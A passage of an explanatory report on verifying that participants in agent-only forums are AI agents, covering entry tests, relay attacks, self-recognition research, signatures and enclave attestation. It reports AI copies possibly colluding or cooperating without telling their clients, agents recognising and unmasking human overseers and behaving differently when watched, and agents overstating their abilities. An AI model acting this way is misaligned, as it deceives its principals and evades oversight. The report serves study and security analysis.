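The number of rounds gives a better idea of how the agent did. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the server recorded only 47, because some sessions ended early on wrong answers. If every session recorded at least one round and *n* of them reached the third, then 3*n* + (20 − *n*) ≤ 47, so *n* is at most 13. The agent therefore passed at most 65 per cent of the sessions, and fewer if it got any third-round question wrong. At least seven sessions ended before the last round, and only two sessions ran over time, so at least five must have ended on a wrong answer.

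The agent was fast enough but failed at least a third of its attempts, so these figures do not support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that it completes the test reliably. Some questions may have been ambiguous, and better models may make fewer mistakes. A forum that used this version would have to allow several tries to avoid turning away capable agents.

### What a relay does to the time limit

In reply to the relay problem, Xu and colleagues argue that a person who takes part at any step will be too slow, but they assume that the person has to read the report. Reading accounts for 136 of the 148 seconds, and a person can skip it by copying the report into a chatbot and copying the answer back. Xu and Li (2026), two of aCAPTCHA's authors, timed eight language models on longer reports in a follow-up, *Proof-of-Agentness*, and recorded median answer times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. At those speeds,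 a person would have roughly nine to thirteen seconds left in each round to copy and paste. Nobody has timed people doing this, and some might well fail when they have to do three rounds in a row. A program that forwards the text automatically would take almost no time.

Relays are much older than language models. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* traces the idea to a puzzle the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl who hardly knows chess plays two grandmasters by post. She sends each one's moves to the other, so in effect they play each other, and she gets either one win or two draws. Each grandmaster is facing the other's moves but thinks they are the girl's.

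Engineers face the same problem with contactless cards and car keys, where a thief can relay signals between a car and a key inside the owner's house. The most popular countermeasure, according to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), is a distance-bounding protocol, in which the car measures how long the key takes to respond. Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so even a very small extra delay shows that the key is too far away.

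This defence doesn't work for entry tests. A key responds almost instantly, so a small delay is noticeable, but an agent takes several seconds, and the time varies from question to question. An extra tenth of a second for forwarding would be too small to notice. Measuring distance wouldn't help either, because an agent's model usually runs in a provider's data centre, far from the operator.

The exception that Xu and colleagues allow, for a person with the right outside tools, therefore covers anyone who has an ordinary agent.

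### After entry

Even a perfect test would show only whether an agent was answering at the time. An aCAPTCHA session ends when the server accepts the last answer, and the design leaves other systems to link that result to an account or key. If the service then issues a credential, anyone who holds it has access.

BOTCHA's developers make this handover easy. An agent that passes receives a credential that lasts an hour and a link to give to "your human", who can click it to browse the protected site. Websites can tie the credential to one internet address, but a person and an agent at the same desk usually share an address. The developers say they only want to block casual human access. In their view, someone who writes a script that solves the test with a language model has built an agent.

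These tests therefore shut out only people who have no agent and can't write a script. Those people can't post, and they can't read either if the service also puts its pages behind the test. The tests don't encrypt anything, so the service's staff can still read every message. An overseer can also see inside such a forum by sending an agent.

### Proof-of-Agentness

In October 2026 Xu and Li proposed Proof-of-Agentness to keep out scripts, having given up the attempt to exclude people. A script can send a website thousands of junk requests using almost no computing power, whereas a language model needs computing power every time it reads a page or writes a reply. CAPTCHAs protect websites by requiring human attention from visitors, and Xu and Li want agents' websites to require a model's computation in the same way.

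Proof-of-Agentness sets out to prove that a language model is participating in an interaction, which is a looser standard than aCAPTCHA's. A simple script that forwards each question to a model meets the Proof-of-Agentness standard, but it fails aCAPTCHA's definition of an agent because it can't act.

The new challenges are still technical reports with questions, but a program assembles them from prepared parts. It picks one of 40 templates, fills the gaps with random names and values, and calculates the answer from those values. In one example, a 624-word report describes six enzymes, drugs and receptors (the parts of a cell that drugs attach to). The report gives IC50 values for two of the receptors, scattered through the text. An IC50 value is the amount of a substance needed to block half of some activity. The values are 0.14 and 8.35, and the visitor has to say which receptor has the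 higher one. A person could find the answer with a search function and a little time. The server needs about a third of a millisecond to make a challenge and check the answer.

Eight language models each answered the same 100 questions and got 772 of the 800 answers right (96.5 per cent). The best two scored 100 per cent and the worst scored 85. Two of the failures were food-safety questions that a Claude model did not answer because its safety filter blocked them. A simple script that looked for words near those in the question scored 21 per cent, and another that looked for fixed sentence patterns scored 4 per cent.

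Although the script scored only 21 per cent, it needed about three milliseconds per question and would get in after about five attempts on average if a website let it keep trying. Twenty of the 100 questions were comparisons between two named things, and picking one at random would get half of those right. If a website required three correct answers in a row, and each answer was independent of the others, the script's chance of passing would fall to about 0.9 per cent, while an average model's would fall only to about 90 per cent.

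Both scripts were also written by the researchers themselves, not by people who wanted to get in. Xu and Li say the website must keep its templates secret and replace them from time to time, because an attacker who had seen enough challenges could write rules for them. With only 40 templates, this might not take long. An attacker could also have a language model study the challenges once and write the script.

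### Recognising agents by how they shop

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents by how they use a website, without giving them a test. Twelve people from their institute each did three shopping tasks twice on a copy of an online shop. One task was to find a USB drive for at most 22 dollars. With six kinds of script and three kinds of agent included, there were 720 visits: 72 by people, 432 by scripts and 216 by agents.

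People moved the pointer and scrolled more than scripts or agents did. Agents typically left 3.2 seconds between requests, compared with 0.6 for people and 0.4 for scripts. Xu and Li don't trust such timings on their own because anyone can change them, so they combined 40 features of each visit, including the size of the browser window and the order of clicks and scrolls. They trained four standard machine-learning classifiers to identify whether each visit came from a person, a script or an agent.

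The four classifiers correctly labelled 553, 600, 554 and 593 of the 600 visits in the test set, an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent. All four recognised every visit by a person.

However, the test set included only four people, with six visits each. The other eight had supplied the training data. A method that fails for one person in three would still recognise all four about one time in five. The result is therefore weak evidence about people in general, and even weaker evidence about people trying to pass as agents.

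Scripts matter more for Xu and Li's purpose, and here the results varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The simplest classifier, logistic regression, made no mistakes on two of the tasks. On the third, which involved choosing two wireless mice, it mistook 47 of the 120 script visits (39 per cent) for agent visits. The training and test data also came from the same programs, with only the shopping task changed. The study therefore shows how well the classifiers recognise familiar programs on a new task, but an attacker would probably use an unfamiliar program.

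A larger study, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), supports the claim that people and current agents behave differently. It compared 56 students with seven browsing agents, each of which visited a specially built website 1,000 times. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such behavior detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a large internet security company, detected one. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

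Their aim was to help ordinary websites spot agents, but an agent-only site could use the same method to spot people. It would catch a person who clicks through the site by hand, but not one who tells an agent what to post, because the site would record only the agent's typing and scrolling.

### One check or many

Xu and Li recognise that a visitor can use a language model to pass the challenge and then use a script for everything else. How much this matters depends on how many requests a pass covers. A challenge used 1,647 tokens on average. If a pass covers a single request, every request uses that many tokens. If it covers 100 requests, the average falls to about 16 tokens per request, and bulk abuse again takes little compute.

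More frequent checks fix this, but they also block more honest agents. An agent with a 96.5 per cent chance of passing each check has only about a 49 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row. The website would have to allow second attempts, which would also help scripts. Xu and Li suggest watching visitors' behaviour most of the time and setting a challenge only when it looks suspicious, though a script that imitates an agent's habits could then avoid the challenge.

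Frequent checks are much less effective against people than against scripts. A script loses its cost advantage if it has to call a language model for every request, but a person with an agent was going to use the agent anyway.

A website that wants to make bulk requests expensive can also charge for them. BOTCHA lets agents skip the puzzle for a tenth of a US cent, and Browser Use accepts payments from agents that have a cryptocurrency wallet. A fee discourages mass sign-ups without the website having to determine whether the payer is a person, a script or an agent.

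### Agents that test each other

Xu and colleagues also propose that two agents could test each other when they first meet, without a website or central authority. They wrote public instructions that any agent can follow. One agent makes up a new report and question, uses a separate call to a language model to check that the question has one clear answer, then sends the test to the other agent and times the reply. In their example, the reply arrives after 2.34 seconds, within the 30-second limit. The other agent can then test the first in the same way.

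Publishing the instructions does little harm, because each question is new. But the quality of the test depends on the testing agent's model, and a weak model may write ambiguous or overly easy questions. Xu and colleagues report no trial in which two agents tested each other.

A relay can also defeat mutual testing without using an agent. Suppose the office-chair buyer's agent and the seller's agent test each other, and an employee of a rival firm controls a machine on the path between them. The machine passes each agent's question to the other. Both agents answer correctly and in time, and each rightly concludes that an agent wrote the answers. The employee, who couldn't have passed either test, can then read the whole negotiation. To prevent this, the two agents would need to encrypt their messages with keys that each side had checked.

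*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines keys with tests. Each agent has an identifier recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, and carries signed statements about what it may do. Before two agents work together, one tests the other with tasks that check its current state, such as whether it still has the right context and enough capacity.

The tests are there because an agent can prove its identity and still misrepresent its abilities. The AgentDID paper cites an analysis of A2A, a standard for messages between agents, in which the security firm Trustwave found that a malicious agent could exaggerate its abilities on its card and attract most of the work without impersonating anyone. For example, a furniture seller's agent might prove that it belongs to the seller but be unable to process an order.

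The keys make it harder for an outsider to pose as either agent. They don't distinguish an agent from its operator, because in AgentDID the operator who sets up the agent also generates its keys. The operator can let the agent pass the test and then write the messages in its place.

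## Recognising another model by its writing

An operator who takes over a conversation from their agent has the right keys but may word messages differently. If the other agent could notice the change, it could detect people without setting a puzzle or checking a credential.

Research on this covers three easily confused tasks: telling machine text from human text, naming the model that wrote a text, and self-recognition, in which a model identifies its own text. A model that can recognise its own writing can also recognise a copy's, because two agents that run the same model write alike unless their instructions differ. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model may correctly judge that a machine wrote a text without recognising the text as its own.

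### Early tests of self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries of news articles. Each model was shown one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model and had to pick out its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After extra training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both passed 90 per cent.

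All three models did worse when they saw only one summary, which is closer to what an agent faces on a forum. In this version, GPT-4 hardly ever identified a summary as its own, even when it was.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based their test in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* on the security questions that banks ask. Ten models wrote questions meant to help them recognise their own answers, such as a request to invent an entity with three unique powers. All ten answered the questions, and each then tried to pick its own answer from a small set.

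Claude 3 Opus preferred its own answer to GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 preferred its own answer to Opus's only about 30 per cent of the time, well below chance. Both results make sense if the models were choosing the better answer rather than recognising their own, and Davidson and colleagues found this pattern across most of the ten models. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the summary experiment, so choosing the better answer may also explain part of its score.

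### The signal is there, but models miss it

Models have distinctive writing styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five chat models. It correctly identified the source of new texts 97.1 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Much of the signal is in word choice, since a classifier still reached 88.9 per cent on texts with shuffled words. Classifiers trained on paraphrased or translated texts also passed 90 per cent. Accuracy was lower, at 59.8 per cent, for telling apart four sizes of the same model.

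Models without such training do much worse. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, showed ten models texts written by the same ten and asked which model had written each. The models were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with those two families.

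In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet. This points to a general difficulty for new models, because developers gather most of a model's training text before its release. That text includes plenty of writing by the model's predecessors but almost nothing published under its own name.

A model that appears to recognise its own writing may also just be choosing the longer text. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested models on computer code, and GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok 4 Fast's in 82 per cent of pairs. Always picking the longer program would have scored 97.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 wrote shorter programs than its rivals and was right only about 30 per cent of the time. When models saw a single program, their accuracy, averaged over their own programs and other models', was between 49 and 58 per cent.

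### Personas and roles

One open model, Llama 3.1 70B, recognises its own writing under simple conditions. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), it put the probability that it had written its own one-sentence summaries at 0.85 to 0.88 on average, and close to zero for summaries by people. But the figure was 0.05 for a summary it had written in the character of a pirate. It also attributed to itself summaries by its base model, the version before it was trained to be an assistant. So it seems to recognise text that it might have written in its usual voice.

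This matters for agents because operators give them characters to play. If an agent is instructed to be a lobster prophet, a copy without those instructions might not recognise it.

A model can also react to its own text when no one asks it who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain five models were about each next word as they read answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models they tested and grew with model size. It also seems to be separate from what a model reports when asked about authorship, because Llama relied on a different internal process when it judged whether someone else had written the opening of its answer.

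Some of the ways a model may recognise its own text would not work on text written by a copy. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same message in a conversation as the model's own turn, as the user's turn and as a system instruction. In 13 of 25 models, the internal activity for the model's own turn differed from that for the other two. Only the role attached to the message could explain the difference, and a copy's message would normally arrive in another role. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models compare what they wrote with what they had intended to write, but a model that receives a copy's message has no earlier intention to compare it with.

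### Naming the maker

The newest models are far better at naming the company behind a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked five models who had written each one, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models cited cues such as Claude's quiet endings and Gemini's clichés.

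Fable 5.2 was right for only 35 per cent of the texts from the other eight companies. It named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A Claude agent can therefore probably tell that a long text came from a Claude model, but not that it came from a copy of itself.

Judges may even get the model family wrong. The three best judges attributed to Claude at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training models on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance.

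These were finished pieces of writing, and most messages between agents are shorter. Desai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues in which models reliably recognised conversation partners from their own model family.

### Playing against a copy

Davidson and colleagues imagine two copies of the same lawyer representing opposite sides of a dispute. Each could predict the other's moves by asking what it would do in the other's position, and might go easier on the other without telling its client.

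Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether such a belief changes behaviour, using a repeated public goods game. In each round, players decide how many of their points to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. Four models played after reading that they faced either "another AI agent" or themselves. Being told they faced themselves significantly changed how readily they cooperated. Long and Teplica warn that such effects could raise or lower cooperation between real agents for no obvious reason.

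*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) has models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives them information about how similar their partner is. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. An agent scores higher by defecting whatever its partner does, so defecting is the best choice under standard game theory, and models typically defect.

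The calculation changes if the partner is likely to make the same choice. If the probability of this is *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* points on average, while defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. The standard objection is that one agent's choice does not cause the other's. The reply is that two agents may use the same model to decide, so it is odd to treat their choices as independent. The paper concludes that signals of similarity can bring about cooperation.

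In these games the models were told who their partner was, so they did not have to work it out from writing style. Outside a laboratory, anyone can claim to be a copy, and an agent that trusts its own judgement may mistake Kimi for Claude. Operators also may not want their agents to cooperate. If the office-chair buyer's agent stops haggling because the seller's agent seems to run the same model, the buyer pays more.

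### The inverted Turing test

In a Turing test, a person questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. In the inverted version, a model is the judge. Desai and colleagues ran a form of this inverted test in which the judge reads one document and cannot ask questions.

The test used 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97.3 per cent of the texts written entirely by a machine. Among 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by humans, it mistook one for a machine's. Pangram, a specialised commercial detector, did about equally well. Both would probably do worse on forum posts, which are usually shorter than the test documents' average of 751 words and so give a detector less evidence.

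### When people are rare

Even a good detector can raise many false alarms if the people it looks for are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants to an agents' forum are people typing their own text, and the rest are agents. A detector catches 95 per cent of the people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the agents. On average it flags 47.5 people (95 per cent of 50) and 47.5 agents (5 per cent of 950), so half its alarms are wrong.

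This problem remains with Gemini 4 Carbon, despite its near-perfect record with human texts. It rarely mistakes a person for a machine, which is what matters to a teacher marking essays. For a forum that expels people, the opposite mistake matters, and Carbon took 2.7 per cent of the machine texts for human ones. The table applies Carbon's error rates to the same forum, and to one with only five people among the 1,000.

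| Detector | People among 1,000 applicants | People flagged | Agents flagged | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 5% wrongly flagged | 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon's rates | 50 | 49.9 | 25.7 | 34% |
| 95% caught, 5% wrongly flagged | 5 | 4.8 | 49.8 | 91% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon's rates | 5 | 5.0 | 26.9 | 84% |

The forum could require two flagged texts before it acts. If the errors were independent, the first detector would then flag about 45 of the 50 people and only two or three agents. But the errors probably aren't independent, since an agent with an unusual character will write in the same unusual way each time.

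### The person behind the prose

The main objection to recognising a model by its writing is that style shows what produced the words, not who decided to send them. A person who tells a model what to write and then posts the result looks like a model. Some operators on Moltbook also gave their agents finished texts to post word for word, and a detector would flag those posts as human even though agents sent them. Posting times and browsing behaviour don't show who decided to post either.

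Desai and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they had the models judge a text's ideas separately from its prose. Their sample of 860 documents included some that combined human ideas with prose that a model had written, rewritten or polished. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99.3 per cent of these mixed documents. This suggests that a person's contribution can remain detectable after a model has reworked the wording.

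However, these documents began as human texts, and some had barely changed. In the lightest edits from one collection, the model changed a median of 2 per cent of the words. An operator who tells an agent to argue against a proposal for encryption makes only one decision and leaves the argument, the examples and the order to the agent, so the text would contain little trace of the operator.

Human ideas in a post don't show that a person is in control, either. An agent might decide on its own to post a summary of its operator's research, and the ideas would still be human.

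### Overseers who post

Some overseers may want to join an agents' channel, for example to ask members about a suspicious plan. If they write their own posts, a capable model could probably tell that the writer is human. A newcomer might stand out even sooner in a group that has developed its own slang.

The model might also be able to identify the person writing. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments written after its training data ended, with no web access. It named the account behind 69 per cent of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the past year, but only 2 per cent of those by users with no recent activity there. It also named the reviewer in 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. A well-known safety researcher would therefore be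 much easier to identify than a member of a company's security team who has published little.

Having a model paraphrase the posts only partly hides who wrote them. It cut the accuracy of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, in attributing Reddit comments from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent. Letting an agent write the posts from a short instruction would probably hide more. Models could name the reviewer for only 1 to 4 per cent of the published peer reviews that Pangram had labelled as machine-written. An overseer who has an agent write the posts is using a relay, and other members would have no more reason to suspect that agent than any other.

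In these experiments the researchers asked the model who the author was, but an agent busy with another task may never consider whether it is reading a person's writing. The harness can also affect whether a model answers. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when it ran inside the coding agent Claude Code, but for only 14 when the researchers queried it directly.

Agents may change what they write if they notice a person. Long and Teplica's result makes this plausible, but they compared two descriptions of an AI partner and did not include a human one. An overseer who wants to see how agents behave undisturbed can read the logs, which adds no text to the channel for an agent to recognise.

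## Cryptographic proof: Web Bot Auth signatures and the TEE_HEE experiment

A person can pass an entry test by handing it to an agent, and can match an agent's style by letting the agent write, but neither method gives the person a secret key. If an agent's machine holds a key that no person can obtain, a message signed with that key must have come from the machine. The hard part is showing that no person can obtain the key.

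### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose the hash of a message is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had changed the message so that its hash was 5, the check would have failed.

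Anyone could work out the private key in this example by trying a few numbers. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and no publicly known method can find the private key from the public one in a reasonable time on today's computers.

A valid signature therefore shows that someone or something with the private key signed exactly this message. An operator who can copy the key from an agent's machine can sign messages too, and those signatures will look the same as the agent's.

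### A signed request to a website

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that lets automated visitors sign their requests to websites. Programs have long announced their names when they visit a site, but any program can give a false name. OpenAI already signs requests from the cloud browser that ChatGPT uses, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains. Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT to look at office chairs on a furniture shop's website:

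1. OpenAI has already published its public keys at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
2. The browser signs its request to the shop. It attaches the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and a pointer to chatgpt.com.
3. The shop fetches the public keys and checks the signature. Security companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai can do this for the shop automatically.

The current draft of the standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), limits what the shop may conclude from a signature. The shop learns that whoever signed the request holds a key published on chatgpt.com, and that whoever controls that domain vouches for the key. It does not learn who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

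The signature may not cover the message, either. In August 2025, Willison looked at a signed request from ChatGPT's agent. The signature was valid for an hour and covered the site's name, the type of request, the page and the pointer to the keys. It did not cover the body of the request, which carries the text when an agent posts a comment. Encryption normally protects the body from outsiders, but a company that handles the site's traffic could change the text without invalidating the signature.

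Agents can prevent this by including a hash of the body in what they sign. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch a page. They require an agent to sign little more than the site's name. If it signs only that, anyone who sees the request can reuse its signature for any page and any text on that site until the signature expires. They recommend a limit of 24 hours.

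### People can send signed requests

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", which means that end users can control the agent. A customer can therefore dictate a product review word for word and have ChatGPT post it in a request with a valid OpenAI signature.

The sender need not be an agent in this report's sense, either. Meunier and Major give Chromium, a web browser, and curl, a command-line tool for fetching web pages, as examples of an "agent". Neither contains a language model. A person could also buy a domain, publish a key there and sign requests by hand. Even so, Xu and colleagues report that Google's reCAPTCHA service counts visitors as "agentic" based on what they declare about themselves, including these signatures.

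Signatures are more useful for holding someone responsible. Visa has built a payment system on Web Bot Auth that lets shops recognise registered agents and link them to the customers they are buying for. If an order is fraudulent, the shop can start its investigation with that agent and customer.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, limited the project to websites that mainly serve people and didn't intend the standard for agent-only spaces. The charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* excludes connections between agents, checks on the end user, and ways of telling people from bots that don't sign. An agents' forum could still require signatures, but a signature would only show that a visitor holds a key, not that the visitor is an agent.

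The work is also behind schedule. The IETF approved the working group in October 2025 and expected finished specifications by the end of April 2026, but the group did not adopt its first version of the current draft until 1 September 2026. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a trial in which the company signs only some requests from some of its agents. It advises websites to keep checking internet addresses as well.

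Some engineers questioned the approach from the beginning. At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Eric Rescorla and two others wanted the group to define the problem first, according to the minutes. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to recognise the bots they want and limit how much those bots do, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would give bots' users more privacy, but a website investigating a harmful post would have less evidence of who sent it.

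### Signed agent cards

The Agent2Agent standard, which reached version 1.0 in 2026 according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*, lets operators sign the card that describes an agent. The office-chair buyer's agent reads the seller's card before it has any reason to trust the seller. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, lists the risks of a replaced card. Someone who replaced it could send the buyer's agent to a different server, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities the real agent lacks.

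According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the seller's software puts the card into a standard format, so that differences in spacing or order don't affect the signature, and signs the result. The buyer's software fetches the seller's public key, puts the card into the same format and checks the signature. The check helps only if the buyer knows whose key to expect, because someone who replaces the whole card can sign the replacement with their own key. Both signing and checking are optional in AG2's toolkit.

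A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it, but the seller may still have exaggerated the agent's abilities. The signature covers only the card, so an employee of the seller could type every message that follows.

### How attestation works

With both signed requests and signed cards, the operator has the key. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, is meant to remove this weakness. The machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what is inside. A program running in the enclave can generate a key that never leaves it.

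Attestation lets other people verify that such a program is really running. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and the processor signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker vouches for. Someone elsewhere can then hash the published code and compare the result with the measurement. Changing even one character of the program would change the measurement, so if the two match and the signature is valid, the machine is running the published program.

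A person could still forward a genuine attestation from somebody else's enclave and then write the messages themselves. To prevent this, the program includes its public key in the statement that the processor signs, and signs its later messages with the private key. A person who forwards the attestation doesn't have the private key, so they can't sign their own messages with it.

### TEE_HEE, an agent with its own password

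TEE_HEE was an agent with an account on X. TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", another name for a secure enclave. Its makers came from Nous Research, a developer of open AI models, and the Teleport team at Flashbots, an Ethereum blockchain research organisation. They launched it on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*.

Followers of Truth Terminal, a popular AI account on the same site, had to trust that the person who copied out and posted the model's words added nothing of his own. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. TEE_HEE's makers wanted to solve this problem. A developer's promise to forget the password would not be enough, since nobody can check whether a person has forgotten something.

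The makers gave the enclave the login details of an email account and an X account. The program inside replaced both passwords with ones it generated. It also closed the other ways into the X account, including its phone number, connected apps and open sessions. It held the key to an Ethereum wallet, so it could send and receive cryptocurrency. After that it posted every 30 minutes.

The processor produced the attestation immediately after the password change and included the name of the X account in it. Anyone who read the published code could see that the program took over the account before requesting the attestation, so a valid attestation with that name showed that the takeover had already happened. Checking this took some effort because Nous Research's post has the word "TODO" in place of directions to the attestation and the packaged program, although it ends with links to the code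 and the measurement.

The program was designed to release the login details seven days after the launch by printing them in a log that the makers could read, so that they could recover the account or give it to another agent. The proof of exclusive control therefore covered at most the week up to 5 November 2024. The account and its attestation could both outlast that week, and someone who saw the attestation later without reading the code might think the makers were still locked out.

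Thirty-four minutes after the makers announced the agent, someone created a cryptocurrency called $TEE. Phala, which was involved in the enclave software TEE_HEE ran on, said that neither the agent nor its makers were behind the token.

Later work used enclaves to enforce rules as well as to lock people out. In *TEE.CEO*, another project on Flashbots' forum, agents scored projects that people sent them on X and gave test tokens to some. It also offered permissions to post from an account, and the hardware limited each permission to one use.

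### Whom an observer has to trust

The makers of TEE_HEE wrote that their method let an AI prove it was "free from human meddling". If the enclave worked, the claim holds for the makers themselves, who could not log in and write a post during that week. No entry test or ordinary signature could have shown this. But several other parties could still have interfered.

| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
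| Intel, the chip maker | Vouch for a false attestation |
| The makers | Write the program, switch off the machine, and recover the account after a week |
| OpenRouter, the service that supplied the language model | Change the model's replies |
| X | Suspend the account or reset its password |
| The email provider | Open the mailbox and use it to reset the X password |

The largest gap was that the language model ran outside the enclave. The program sent a request to OpenRouter and posted the text it received. If an OpenRouter employee had replaced the model's reply with their own text, the enclave would have posted it and the attestation would still have been valid. Nous Research acknowledges that the experiment relied on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Some newer AI processors also have a protected mode, so an operator can now run an open model inside the protected area.

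People could still influence the agent through what it reads. If it reads replies to its posts, they can suggest topics, argue with it or trick it into repeating something. The makers also chose the model and wrote the program that calls it. If an operator used a SOUL.md file to tell an agent in an enclave to preach a new religion, attestation could show that nobody had changed the file since launch, but the religion would still be the operator's idea.

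Even so, observers would know more than they did on Moltbook, where these files stayed on operators' machines. Anyone can read a file that is part of the published program and judge how much of the agent's behaviour it explains.

The measurement has to cover everything that affects what the enclave does, and sometimes it can't. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* mentions enclaves that run trading strategies whose code outsiders may not inspect, so the measurement can't include the strategies. It would also miss any instructions an agent downloads after it starts. Moltbook's agents, for example, fetched a new heartbeat file at every check, so an enclave running such an agent would keep the same measurement while the instructions changed.

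At best, attestation proves that nobody could use a certain key except through a certain published program. It can't prove that no person is in control, because the program itself may leave people some control. Someone has to read the program to find out how much.

### Physical attacks

All of this assumes that the enclave's data and keys stay secret. In 2025, several groups of academic researchers published attacks on enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker with physical access to the machine could read data that the enclave was supposed to protect. Some of the attacks also recovered keys used to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary program, or a person at a keyboard, look like an approved program in an enclave.

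The chip makers replied that they had not designed these products to resist physical attacks. A bank that rents an enclave in a guarded data centre and mainly worries about hackers may accept that, but it is a much bigger problem for a project like TEE_HEE, because the people it tries to lock out may have physical control of the machine. Flashbots itself lists a clear account of physical attackers as a requirement for its enclave projects.

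An operator can reduce the problem by running the agent in a large cloud company's data centre, where the operator can't open the machine. But observers then have to trust the cloud company. They also need proof that the machine is there, because a measurement of the program doesn't show where it is running.

### A forum for attested agents

Suppose the owner of an agents' forum admits only programs running in enclaves and publishes a list of approved measurements. Each agent proves that it is running an approved program and signs its posts with a key kept inside the enclave. An operator can't take the key and post by hand, as people could on Moltbook.

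The owner then has to decide which programs to approve. OpenClaw, the harness that most Moltbook agents used, carries out whatever its operator asks. If the forum approves OpenClaw, an operator can tell the agent to post a finished text word for word. The attestation is then valid and the post comes from a real agent, even though a person wrote the text.

To prevent this, the forum would have to approve only programs that accept no instructions from their operators after they start. Such an agent could talk to other agents, but it couldn't buy chairs or answer its operator's email, because those jobs depend on instructions. It might still pick up text from people through websites or other agents. Such a forum is possible for experiments like TEE_HEE, but it would exclude most of the agents people use.

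A forum that accepted those limits could also encrypt its posts so that only approved enclaves could read them. Moltbook tried only to stop people from posting, but this forum would also stop them from reading, even if they operated the agents or worked for the forum.

### Private conversations with models

Companies already use enclaves to keep conversations private, mainly for people's benefit. Users ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and with an ordinary service they have to trust the provider not to read what they write. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software that Apple has published for inspection can read it. Apple designed the servers to delete the data after replying and to prevent its own staff from seeing it. WhatsApp and Google announced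 services on similar principles in 2025.

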